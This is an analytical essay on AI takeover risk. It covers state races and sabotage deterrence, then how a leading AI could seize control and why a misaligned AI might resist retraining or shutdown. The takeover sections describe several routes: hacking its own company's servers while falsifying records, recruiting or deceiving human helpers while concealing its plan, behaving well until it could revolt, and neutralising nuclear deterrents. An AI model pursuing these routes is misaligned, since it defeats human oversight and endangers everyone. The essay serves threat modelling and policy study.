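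Some of the measures have side effects. More AI projects would shorten the lag, but they would also make it harder for humanity to decide against building such AIs or to catch a dangerous one. More varied designs would make it harder to disable every AI with one method, but also harder to align them all with one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more confident about making failure worse for an AI and keeping each AI uncertain about its position.

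### What the model leaves out

The contest is a single strike, after which the victim is either finished or safe for good. That may suit a hacking attack on a single system, but it is less suited to a longer struggle in which an AI might lose some of its data centres, recover and fight on. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves think that disempowering humanity would be more like a conventional war.

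The draft's simple model leaves out humans because they have no takeoff time or lag time, although they own the chips, supply the power and could switch either AI off. Goldstein later treated their case separately in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which uses a bargaining model of war instead of a race between attack and defence.

The simple model also rules out an attack by the side that is behind, but a later version allows it. The second AI can strike at LT + TT + AT and the leader can have a defence at TT + DT, so the second AI succeeds only if AT + LT is less than DT. With a lag (LT) of 30 days and an attack time (AT) of 10 days, the leader would have to be undefended for more than 40 days for the attack to succeed. The second AI also risks being destroyed while it prepares. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that it would rarely attack.

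A rival state is in a different position, because it can attack the leader's data centres with the forces it already has. It doesn't need to wait for an AI of its own. If it takes N days to notice the danger and S days to strike, it can act in time if

N + S < TT + AT.

The length of the takeoff now matters, because only one side goes through one. A state that needs four months to notice the takeoff and two to prepare an attack would have six months to spare if the takeoff lasted a year, but would be too late if it lasted two weeks. A preventive attack is therefore feasible mostly in slow takeoffs, unless governments act on early warnings.

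### Why a state might attack a rival's AI project

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that an American race to superintelligence makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and governments understand this. But a government that understands this will see a rival's project as a threat to its own survival. The threat is clearest for nuclear powers, since a decisive advantage would have to undermine their ability to retaliate.

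Katzke and Futerman argue that a state might attack its rival even though nuclear retaliation might be as bad for it as losing the race. The state might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, judging that its rival would not start a nuclear war over them. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who fell behind regularly entered direct military conflict.

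The leader's promise to keep its AI under control would not remove rivals' motive to stop it. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a misaligned American superintelligence that disempowered both countries would be no better for China than American dominance. China would therefore have reason to fear the project whether or not the United States kept control of its AI.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. Rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing, so there would be no reason to race against them. The leader might try to hide its project, but the huge data centres, electricity and many researchers it needs would be hard to conceal. Finally, rivals might think they could still win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. Espionage makes the leader's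 position worse, because rivals who can steal its work will keep pace and those who can't will have more reason to attack.

The argument that a leader could not keep its progress secret is weaker than the rest. *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity* includes a scenario in which a nuclear power secretly reaches superintelligence first and uses its advantage to control other countries. If better software produced most of the gain, a developer could use data centres that everyone already knew about, and rivals would see nothing new from outside.

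### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes using the danger of preventive attack to create stability. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, which should deter it from trying. Rivals would act if they saw a project as an imminent threat to their survival because its owner might gain a monopoly on power or lose control of the AI. Sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to physical strikes on data centres.

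They consider the threat credible because AI projects are fairly easy to damage and doing nothing could be fatal. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that states would be tempted to sabotage one another anyway, and that the right stabilising measures could turn that temptation into deterrence.

Deterrence of this kind needs a trigger that both sides can see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress reliably is harder than the proposal assumes. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't detect the ideas that make its chips more productive. A state that misses the critical step will sabotage too late, and one that mistakes an ordinary training run for that step may start a needless conflict. Spies would help, and IAPS expects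 China to watch American AI development closely and competently. But even a well-informed spy would have to judge which of several promising results was about to become decisive, and the developers may not know that either.

MAIM requires governments to know quite precisely who is ahead. This also conflicts with Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's advice to keep each AI unsure of its position, so that it hesitates to attack. Both aims might be possible if inspectors shared their findings with governments but kept them from the AIs, though this would be hard once governments relied on AI to analyse intelligence.

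A second problem is that sabotage may not be enough. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traces the idea to earlier calls for an international ban whose signatories would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such a regime works only if states can detect and stop some level of progress, and if stopping it prevents smarter-than-human AI. Destroying chips delays a project, but it doesn't erase what the researchers have learned, and copies of the model may survive elsewhere.

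Delaying a rival can even make matters worse. If a state that is six months behind sets its rival back by eight, it gains a two-month lead, and the rival now has the same reason to attack. The exchange stops only if both sides hold back their own development, which is why MIRI describes MAIM as a regime that combines limits on a state's own development with threats against other states. Without those limits, mutual sabotage might keep the two sides close together, but only through repeated attacks between nuclear powers.

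Governments also seem unlikely to carry out the threat. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* rejects the proposal, and Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would launch a preventive war over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a project. Physical strikes would require China or the United States to attack a nuclear-armed country over an activity that looked harmless.

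Rendall and colleagues think war is still possible. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take that risk again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was clearly in the middle of an intelligence explosion. War could also begin over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, because an AI race would make a crisis there more dangerous. AI power is harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so both sides might go to war expecting to win.

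The decision to attack a leading rival can depend on the quality of the warning. Suppose a government considers nuclear war and domination by a rival equally bad. It believes that a strike carries a 10% risk of nuclear war and, if it doesn't cause one, halves the risk of domination. If the government puts the risk of domination at 30% without a strike, attacking lowers the total risk of disaster to 23.5%. If it puts that risk at 15%, attacking raises the total to about 17%. It would therefore attack only in the first case, but the government could not reliably determine which case it was in from any existing measure of AI progress.

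*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2025) proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. States would not need to make such threats believable, but each would have to trust the other to hold back.

### Whether states are bound to race

Katzke and Futerman think the AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does too. The usual argument against restraint treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer a joint pause. In Katzke and Futerman's view, however, a race could lead to war or to loss of control, and even a successful project would concentrate so much power in a few hands that it could end democracy in the country that won. If those dangers are large enough, a state does better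 by holding back when its rival does the same.

Katzke and Futerman assign illustrative payoffs of 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice for any state that is more than one-ninth (about 11%) sure that its rival will do the same. This is why they think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. But their result depends on racing alone being worth much less than joint restraint, which supporters of a race deny. If joint restraint were worth only 3, a state would have to be more than 50% sure of its rival's restraint before holding back was the better choice.

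Katzke and Futerman also show how a government that wants above all to survive could still decide to race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it races. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, with results it considers just as bad. Racing then looks safer. An agreement that cut the 20% to 5% would reverse the choice, even if nobody made AI any safer.

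Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verifying compliance with such an agreement. Arms control tends to fail when inspectors cannot tell military from civilian uses, or when inspections reveal too many other secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out from ordinary AI work because it would need the very largest data centres. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues think better algorithms are likely to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run.

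*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed game to find when a moratorium would be in each state's own interest. Each of two states either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which makes it more likely to win but brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if it does. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and each state loses C in a catastrophe. If W is 1, the winner takes everything. The other two variables are the gap in capability between the states (Δ) and the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence (σ). If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), so a given lead counts for less when uncertainty is high.

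Roussel and colleagues find four "worlds", depending on which choices are stable:

- In Preemption, both states race because they fear defeat more than catastrophe.
- In Trust, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects a race.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races, hoping to overtake it.
- In Safe Harmony, both states pause because catastrophe would be so costly.

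When the two states are level, the formulas in the paper's appendix give the following borders between worlds.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | A joint pause becomes stable when C is above | Pausing is best whatever the rival does when C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, a joint pause can last only if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as far below defeat as victory is above it. A government that compares human extinction with the loss of geopolitical influence would easily meet that condition, but one that regards defeat as no better than extinction would not. Rendall and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which corresponds to a C of zero. At that value, a joint pause is stable in the top-row case only if racing carries about a 50% risk of catastrophe, because racing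 alone raises a state's chance of victory from even to near certain.

The government Katzke and Futerman describe, which considers domination and loss of control equally bad, also has a C of zero. In this game, a 10% or 15% risk of losing control would not stop it from racing against an equal rival. The case for restraint must then depend on the danger of war and the chance of detecting a cheating rival before it wins, and the game includes neither.

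A gap between the two states makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. If W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, the leader will pause whenever C is above about 1.4, even if the follower races. The follower will join the pause only if C is above about 3.6. Between those values, the result is Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the follower races because the leader's caution gives it a better chance of winning. A state with a comfortable lead might therefore be willing to slow down, but it could not count on its rival to do the same.

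Roussel and colleagues list several simplifications, including a single round of play and only two states. They expect a pause to be harder with more states. The 15% risk is a round figure based on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. They also point to public polls, expert statements and new government institutes as signs that the perceived harm of losing control has risen since 2023, which would make a moratorium more attractive. According to Rendall and colleagues, governments are restrained from preventive war partly because they don't take superintelligence seriously, so the same change could also make such a war more likely.

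It is uncertain whether states are racing at all. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips. They worry that talk of a race could start one. They also question the plan for a country to build a large lead and later give up part of it for safety. The plan depends on China letting the lead grow without launching a preventive attack, and on an American government choosing to slow down once it was ahead.

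### Whether pacing would keep leads small

In November 2026 the heads of two leading American developers proposed limits on how fast the most advanced AI may progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. The law would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

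The wait would set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. A developer could take at most about six such steps a year with a 60-day wait, and four with a 90-day wait. A rival six months behind would then trail by two or three steps, compared with thirteen if each step took two weeks. The rule would therefore prevent the most extreme leads, but it would not close a gap between two companies that both obeyed it, since both would lose the same number of days. A developer not subject to the law would gain on the others, which would shrink an American lead over China at first and could later reverse it.

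The inspectors might matter more than the wait. A company can now gain a large lead in private. Inspectors inside the company would help a government notice sooner, and the wait would lengthen the takeoff. Both changes would make it easier to intervene before an AI is able to attack. They would help the government that has the inspectors, but a rival government would still have to guess whether the company had a large lead.

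Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only for those who can show adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A shared limit would do more than a delay to close the gap between the leader and its rivals. The leader would have to stop when it reached the limit, and a rival six months behind would catch up six months later. The gap would open again if the leader showed adequate safeguards first and moved to the next limit alone. The limit also wouldn't restrict the number of copies, so a company with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many AIs of the permitted ability.

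Any such ceiling needs a measure that developers cannot cheat. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If he is right, a developer could meet the limit while its AI pulled far ahead in the abilities that matter for power.

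## How an AI with a large lead could take control of the world

An AI that got far ahead of its rivals before anyone stopped it would still run on chips that people own, in buildings that people guard and supply with power. To control the world, it would need hardware that nobody could switch off and workers, human or robotic, to carry out its decisions. It would also have to make armed states give in, including the nine that have nuclear weapons.

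How hard a takeover looks depends on what abilities one assumes the AI has. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND and Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon objects that if an AI may have any ability that physics allows, no defence is possible and there is little left to discuss. He suggests that an AI could not predict a coin toss that a general makes in private to choose a line of attack, or the course of a war that depends on countless events it cannot observe. He adds that even a brilliant weapon design still needs factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree.

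Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, just as viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine. But Pimpale argues that the first dangerous technologies an AI develops will probably be ones people already foresee, because those are easier. H. G. Wells, for example, described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one. Pimpale adds that an AI that fears competitors will use the first technology that works. If Pimpale is right, the known routes cover most of what an AI could do with a lead of a few months or years. They are a poor guide to what an AI decades ahead could do.

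### Weight of numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) argued that AIs could defeat people without being cleverer than them. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI can use the same chips to run a huge number of copies. Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10^30 calculations and that each copy would need 10^14 a second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. That is over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips, and look for ways to fit more copies on each chip.

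Computing has grown quickly since 2022 but is still far from the scale that Karnofsky assumed. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated in October 2025 that the hardware running OpenAI's models could do about 10^25 calculations a day. At that rate, 10^30 calculations would take about 270 years. The same hardware could run just over a million copies at Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 calculations a second per copy. Epoch AI's own method compares the amount of text the models generate with the amount a person would think through in a working day, or the amount a model needs to do a day's worth of software tasks. This gives about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. They could do only the tasks that AI could already handle.

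Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. At that pace, 7 million digital workers would become 300 million in a little under three years, if each still needed the same computing power. The world may already have enough chips for that many, though one AI would have to control all of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the global total at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. OpenAI was running its models on about 480,000 in October 2025, so at the same rate 20 million would support nearly 300 million digital workers.

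Forecasts that assume rapid progress give similar figures. *Counting AGIs* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, author of the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, as expecting perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person.

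AI's abilities have come closer to Karnofsky's scenario than its hardware has. He had to imagine an AI that could do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Binder (2026) reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that by August 2026, researchers at the leading companies had largely stopped writing their own code, and models had begun to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Binder still thought AI was some way from doing all human cognitive work, and compared Claude's attempts to run a small shop to a child running a lemonade stand. Several hundred million AI workers with such uneven skills would be formidable at research and hacking, but might fail at a long campaign that needed all-round competence.

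Having many copies also helps an AI only if the copies act together. Karnofsky thinks that a balance of power among companies and governments would not protect people if their AIs sided with one another. One reader of his essay doubted that AIs working for rival owners could build the necessary trust, because whatever helped them check one another's intentions would also help their overseers. For example, if they plotted by email, an overseer could pose as an AI and ask about the plan. Karnofsky replied that not everyone shared the hypothesis that oversight would be this effective. The objection is weaker for copies of a single AI, which at least come from the same training.

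Even a united population of AIs would be vulnerable at first. Most of the copies would run in a few large data centres, and people who realised what was happening could attack those sites or cut their power. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AIs would need a "headquarters", a place where they could run servers and build equipment safely. They might get one by hacking, recruiting people, or both.

### Breaking into computer systems

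Hacking needs no factories or new materials, so it is probably the fastest route. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could exploit security flaws in their own company's servers and falsify the records to make it look as if they were earning profits for the company while they worked on something else. Rendall and colleagues add that a superintelligence could copy itself across the internet, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. Much of the world's AI hardware is outside the leading developers' control. The five that Epoch AI tracks used the equivalent of about 6 million H100s at the end of 2025, less than a third of the global total it reports.

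Current models are good enough at hacking to alarm governments. Binder reports that the United States temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Rendall and colleagues say that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, citing investigations of a 2026 hacking incident that involved AI agents, OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Neither example shows that an AI could keep control of stolen hardware once the hardware's owners noticed.

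Hacking rarely settles a conflict by itself. Fearon expects a cyberattack on nuclear command systems to disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would then have to use physical force or overthrow the government. Operators can disconnect vital systems from outside networks, and defenders with similar AI can find and fix the flaws an attacker would use. Fearon thinks that if both sides had broken into each other's systems, neither could trust its own equipment, and both might hesitate to start any complicated operation. An AI that could break into everyone else's systems while securing its own would be in a much stronger position, at least until its victims rebuilt theirs.

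### Persuading and recruiting people

An AI without a body can act through people. Karnofsky imagines it winning allies through deception, threats or sincere promises, such as better treatment once the AIs are in charge. The allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, so that the AI's base looked like an ordinary business to the authorities. The base could grow until attacking it seemed likely to bring too many losses, which is how many small countries stay safe today. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests that an AI could send its source code and engineering instructions to governments with little to lose and offer to help them dominate the world.

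An AI could start recruiting people immediately, since this takes no new technology. But anyone it approaches might report it, so the risk of exposure grows with the number of recruits. If each recruit had a 1% chance of revealing the plan, it would stay secret about 90% of the time with ten recruits and about 5% of the time with 300. An AI could reduce the risk by telling most of its helpers nothing about the plan, or by pretending to be a human employer.

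Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, but an AI could be more persuasive than an expert and still fail to win over most of a country. Fearon calls that kind of mass persuasion "fanciful" and expects AI propaganda to produce more division and distrust, as he thinks social media has already done. That division could still help an AI because, as Fearon observes, a society in which nobody trusts anybody is worse at collective action, including action against AI.

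### Economic and industrial growth

An AI could also try to outproduce everyone else. Factories can't make human workers, so the supply of workers limits how many factories are worth building. Binder calculates how fast physical output could grow if robots removed this limit and industries reinvested all their output. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He finds that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months.

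Growth would start slowly because the robots and the tools for making them do not exist yet. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead gives an AI four times its rival's output. Pimpale puts the United States roughly seven months ahead of China, and a lead of that length gives only one and a half times the output. This route favours an AI whose lead is already long. It is also the hardest to hide, since rivals can count power stations and factories from space. Owners and governments can also refuse permission to build, though Binder doubts that refusals would last, because any country that allowed the robots would be far richer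 within a few years.

Wealth doesn't necessarily bring control, especially over a nuclear power. North Korea has about 7% of the United States' population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons keep it quite safe from invasion. Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. He likens a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can win even if it is much weaker. Binder expects an automated economy to outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, but Fearon replies that a superb arms industry would not let its owner take over even North Korea.

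### New weapons and the nuclear deterrent

Superior AI would help an army in ordinary war. Fearon expects early users to gain some territory, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses that once several states had such AI, it would favour defenders, since attackers have to cross open ground under more accurate fire. New weapons would take time to develop because, as Pimpale notes, even an infinitely capable AI would have to wait for experiments. If it instantly completed four-fifths of a ten-year weapons programme, the remaining building and testing would still take two years.

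To take control of the world, the AI would also have to neutralise nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence could do this by using better sensors to find an enemy's weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a disarming strike is nearly impossible today because the attacker does not know where all the launchers and submarines are, and lacks missiles fast and accurate enough to destroy the silos in time. Fearon considers several ways AI might remove such obstacles and proposes a countermeasure to nearly every one.

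| What the AI would have to do | Fearon's countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Destroy every weapon at once | Hide and move weapons, and add decoys |
| Seize or silence the command systems | Isolate them from networks more strictly and use printed random codes |
| Build a near-perfect missile defence | Overwhelm it, or deliver weapons by other means |
| Control the leaders or officers in charge | None, though he thinks nuclear weapons might then be a minor worry |

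Fearon also argues that nobody could be confident in a disarming strike, because it would depend on thousands of uncertain steps and nobody could rehearse it. If an attacker has to destroy 100 weapons and has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it destroys them all only 37% of the time. If it also has a missile defence that stops nine out of ten surviving weapons, the chance that none gets through rises to about 90%. But the chances would not be independent, since one hidden software fault could spoil every shot, and only a rehearsal would reveal that kind of fault.

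In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale also thinks missile defence would make the scheme viable. The United States has only 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success. The necessary technologies already exist, but the obstacle is the cost and time of building enough satellites and interceptors. AI could reduce both by automating design and production. Pimpale notes that most nuclear weapons stay at known bases in peacetime, so a surprise attack would have few hidden targets. He estimates that the United States or China could be ready two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. The other side could enlarge its arsenal or raise its alert level, but he expects the attacker, with better AI, to adapt faster.

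By Pimpale's own numbers, a rival seven months behind would have equally good AI long before the leader finished a programme of two to five years, unless the lead grew in the meantime. The rival would also have time to notice the roughly 100,000 interceptors that the scheme involves putting in orbit, although Pimpale thinks an attacker might disguise some of its preparations. He concedes that preserving the ability to retaliate tends to be much easier than defending against retaliation. AI also helps the side that hides. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends that the American military use it for deception, among other purposes.

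Nuclear powers already respond to this kind of threat. Fearon gives the example of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia developed partly out of concern about American missile defences. The Center for Global Security Research (2026) reports that Russia and China are adapting their nuclear forces to be able to retaliate despite improvements in American precision weapons and missile defence. Russian and Chinese leaders generally believe the balance is shifting in their favour.

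In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace also conclude that deterrence will probably survive. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less sure, but point out that nuclear weapons are simple machines, that an AI can't hack them directly because they aren't connected to a network, and that seawater limits the distance at which a submarine can be heard. They worry that a frightened government might respond by giving more officers authority to launch, or by building a system that retaliates automatically, either of which would make an accidental war more likely.

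Nuclear deterrence also offers only limited protection. Goldstein and Salib note that a nuclear threat is credible only when a country's vital interests are at stake, which is why American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. A state with far better AI could therefore win one proxy war after another without provoking a nuclear response. It might come to dominate most of the world while a few nuclear powers held out. This would fall short of a decisive strategic advantage, but for people in the dominated countries the result might be much the same.

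Fearon's argument is about states using AI against other states, and he says he has no considered view on AIs that act for themselves. Deterrence works by threatening something the attacker values. An AI indifferent to human life would not be deterred by the loss of a city, though threats to its data centres and power supply might deter it. It would also probably begin inside a nuclear state, whose missiles point at other countries. An American president might threaten China to prevent an invasion, but would be very unlikely to launch nuclear weapons at data centres in Virginia. The nuclear objection is therefore strong against conquest from outside, but much weaker against an AI that gains control of its home country's government through hacking or recruitment.

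### Whether the AI could do without people

An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity, because people run the power plants and make the spare parts. Its chips would last about five to seven years. Replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, and much of the expertise is in the heads of engineers around the world. AI Impacts calls such an attack suicide for the AI. Whether an AI would want to harm people is a separate question, but one with long-term goals would have good reason not to destroy what keeps it running.

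An AI that still needed people could wait to take control, or make itself independent first. AI Impacts argues that it would then have to test whether it could run chip factories and power grids, and that people would spot this much more easily than hidden intentions. This argument depends on the test looking suspicious. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate their own work for profit as soon as AI can do it. The AI could then learn every necessary skill openly, with its owners' encouragement.

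In a January 2026 essay, Cotra defined a "self-sufficient" AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. The definition covers the chips, mines, power plants and robots as well as the software. She thought such a population might exist within five years, and that it was more likely than not within ten.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has long covered robots and self-driving cars, thinks self-sufficient AI will take much longer. In their published debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about whether robots lack good brains or good bodies. Cotra thinks the main problem is the brain, which AI progress could fix quickly. Lee points to the dexterity of human hands, to batteries that run down in an hour or two, and to motors that wear out. He puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years below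 10%, and his median estimate is 50 years.

Past robot deployments give Lee some support. He says Waymo's self-driving software already handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but the last 1% proved very hard, and the company still needs years to expand. Starship's delivery robots seemed to work well six years ago and are still not everywhere. Binder's precedent is the remote-controlled arms that operators have used to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, which show that fairly crude machines can do skilled work under competent control. He expects a $30,000 robot to pay for itself in six weeks if it works around the clock in place of people who cost $30 an hour, though that calculation fails if the robot breaks down every week.

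The number of robots matters as much as their quality. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI population. Manufacturers now make at most tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they started at 10,000 and doubled production every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years and would pass 100 million in the fourteenth. If each robot lasted only a year, about 5 million would be working after ten years. Ten years is therefore possible on these assumptions, but it leaves little room for delays. Specialised machines would reduce the number of humanoid robots needed. Cotra also thinks a superintelligence might skip robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines. Lee accepts that this is possible but thinks it could take decades.

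An AI might not need to be fully self-sufficient before it attacked. In a comment on Karnofsky's essay, one reader argued that it could run on existing chips and salvaged parts for decades while it rebuilt industry. Another replied that even a minimal economy of power plants, transport and robot factories would need many thousands of human-like robots, and that a million would probably be enough. Lee doubts that the knowledge needed to make chips would survive. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks.

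An AI's dependence on human workers is a good reason to doubt that it would kill everyone soon, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could take control, since rulers have always depended on the people they rule. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly control the world while people still did essential physical work. Lee can imagine an AI making all of a society's decisions while people with cameras and earpieces follow its instructions, at least a decade before robots could replace them, though he hopes people would refuse. Workers who could stop the power plants would have real bargaining power if they could organise without the AI noticing.

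### Sudden takeover and gradual transfer

Factories, robot armies and missile defences take years to build, which could give a rival state time to notice the danger and strike. An AI that wanted to win within days or weeks would have to rely on hacking, people it had already recruited, and machines that other people had built. A sudden takeover is therefore easier if AI already runs factories, vehicles and weapons.

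Karnofsky thinks that is the likely course. Companies would deploy AIs throughout the economy because it was profitable. If the AIs were hostile, most would behave well and let their numbers grow until they could win together, much as rebels avoid hopeless uprisings. Then they would suddenly revolt. He expects some warning signs, but doubts people would act on them in time, since revolutions also have warning signs and then spread quickly.

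Power could also pass to AI without a revolt. Companies and governments would hand more decisions to AI because it made them faster or better, and those that refused would fall behind. Binder points out that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some power over their governments. Rulers who live on oil money can often ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in that position. Automation would at first strengthen whoever owned the machines, and the AI would gain control only when the owners could no longer understand or reverse its decisions.

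A gradual transfer of control could happen even with several evenly matched AIs, none of which was trying to take over. People would have more time to object than in a sudden takeover, but perhaps no single event would alarm them enough to do so. Cotra suggests tracking how many people the AI population still needs. Tens of millions of workers in many countries would be hard to coerce, but once the number fell to a few thousand, an AI could get by with a small group of willing or frightened helpers.

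## What a dominant AI might do to humanity

An AI with the power to end civilisation would still need a reason to do so, or a reason to do something else that ended civilisation as a side effect. People could exterminate almost any large animal but rarely try to, yet they endanger many species by clearing land for farms. A dominant AI's treatment of humanity would likewise depend on its goals. It might have goals that nobody intended, serve the few people who owned it, or care about humanity as a whole.

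### Why a misaligned AI might want people out of the way

The bleakest forecasts come from MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) and from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the same institute. Both argue first that an AI that can run a company or a research programme for years has to keep working towards the same result when its plans fail. MIRI compares this with Stockfish, a chess program that changes its tactics whenever an opponent blocks it but keeps playing to win. A superintelligence, like Stockfish, would not need feelings to persist in this way.

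The next step in the argument is that the AI would probably pursue the wrong goal. Developers shape an AI's goals indirectly, by rewarding the behaviour they want, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. An AI that gives honest answers in training might value honesty, approval, or something nobody has thought of that happened to earn the reward. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes and left us with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Tests may not reveal the problem, because an AI that wanted power would have good reason to behave well until it could take it.

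Power helps an AI pursue almost any ambitious goal. Karnofsky argues in *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* that an AI with such a goal benefits from making sure that nobody can turn it off. It would also resist retraining, because an AI that wanted to prove theorems would prove fewer of them if its developers retrained it to write poetry. Chips, energy and money are useful for proving theorems and for nearly everything else.

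A dominant AI might harm people for several reasons. They are an obstacle as long as they can interfere with it. They could also build a second superintelligence with different goals, which would be a more serious threat than anything they could do themselves. And they depend on land, water, air and sunlight that the AI could use. MIRI thinks that fast-growing, self-copying industry could make the Earth uninhabitable within months through heat and waste alone. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison with engineers who have nothing against ants but flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric project.

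These motives do not all lead to extinction. A dominant AI could stop people from interfering or building a rival by taking away their data centres and weapons. That would disempower them without killing them, although killing them would be more certain and need less policing. The desire for resources leads to extinction more directly, because people would survive only if the AI deliberately left them enough to live on.

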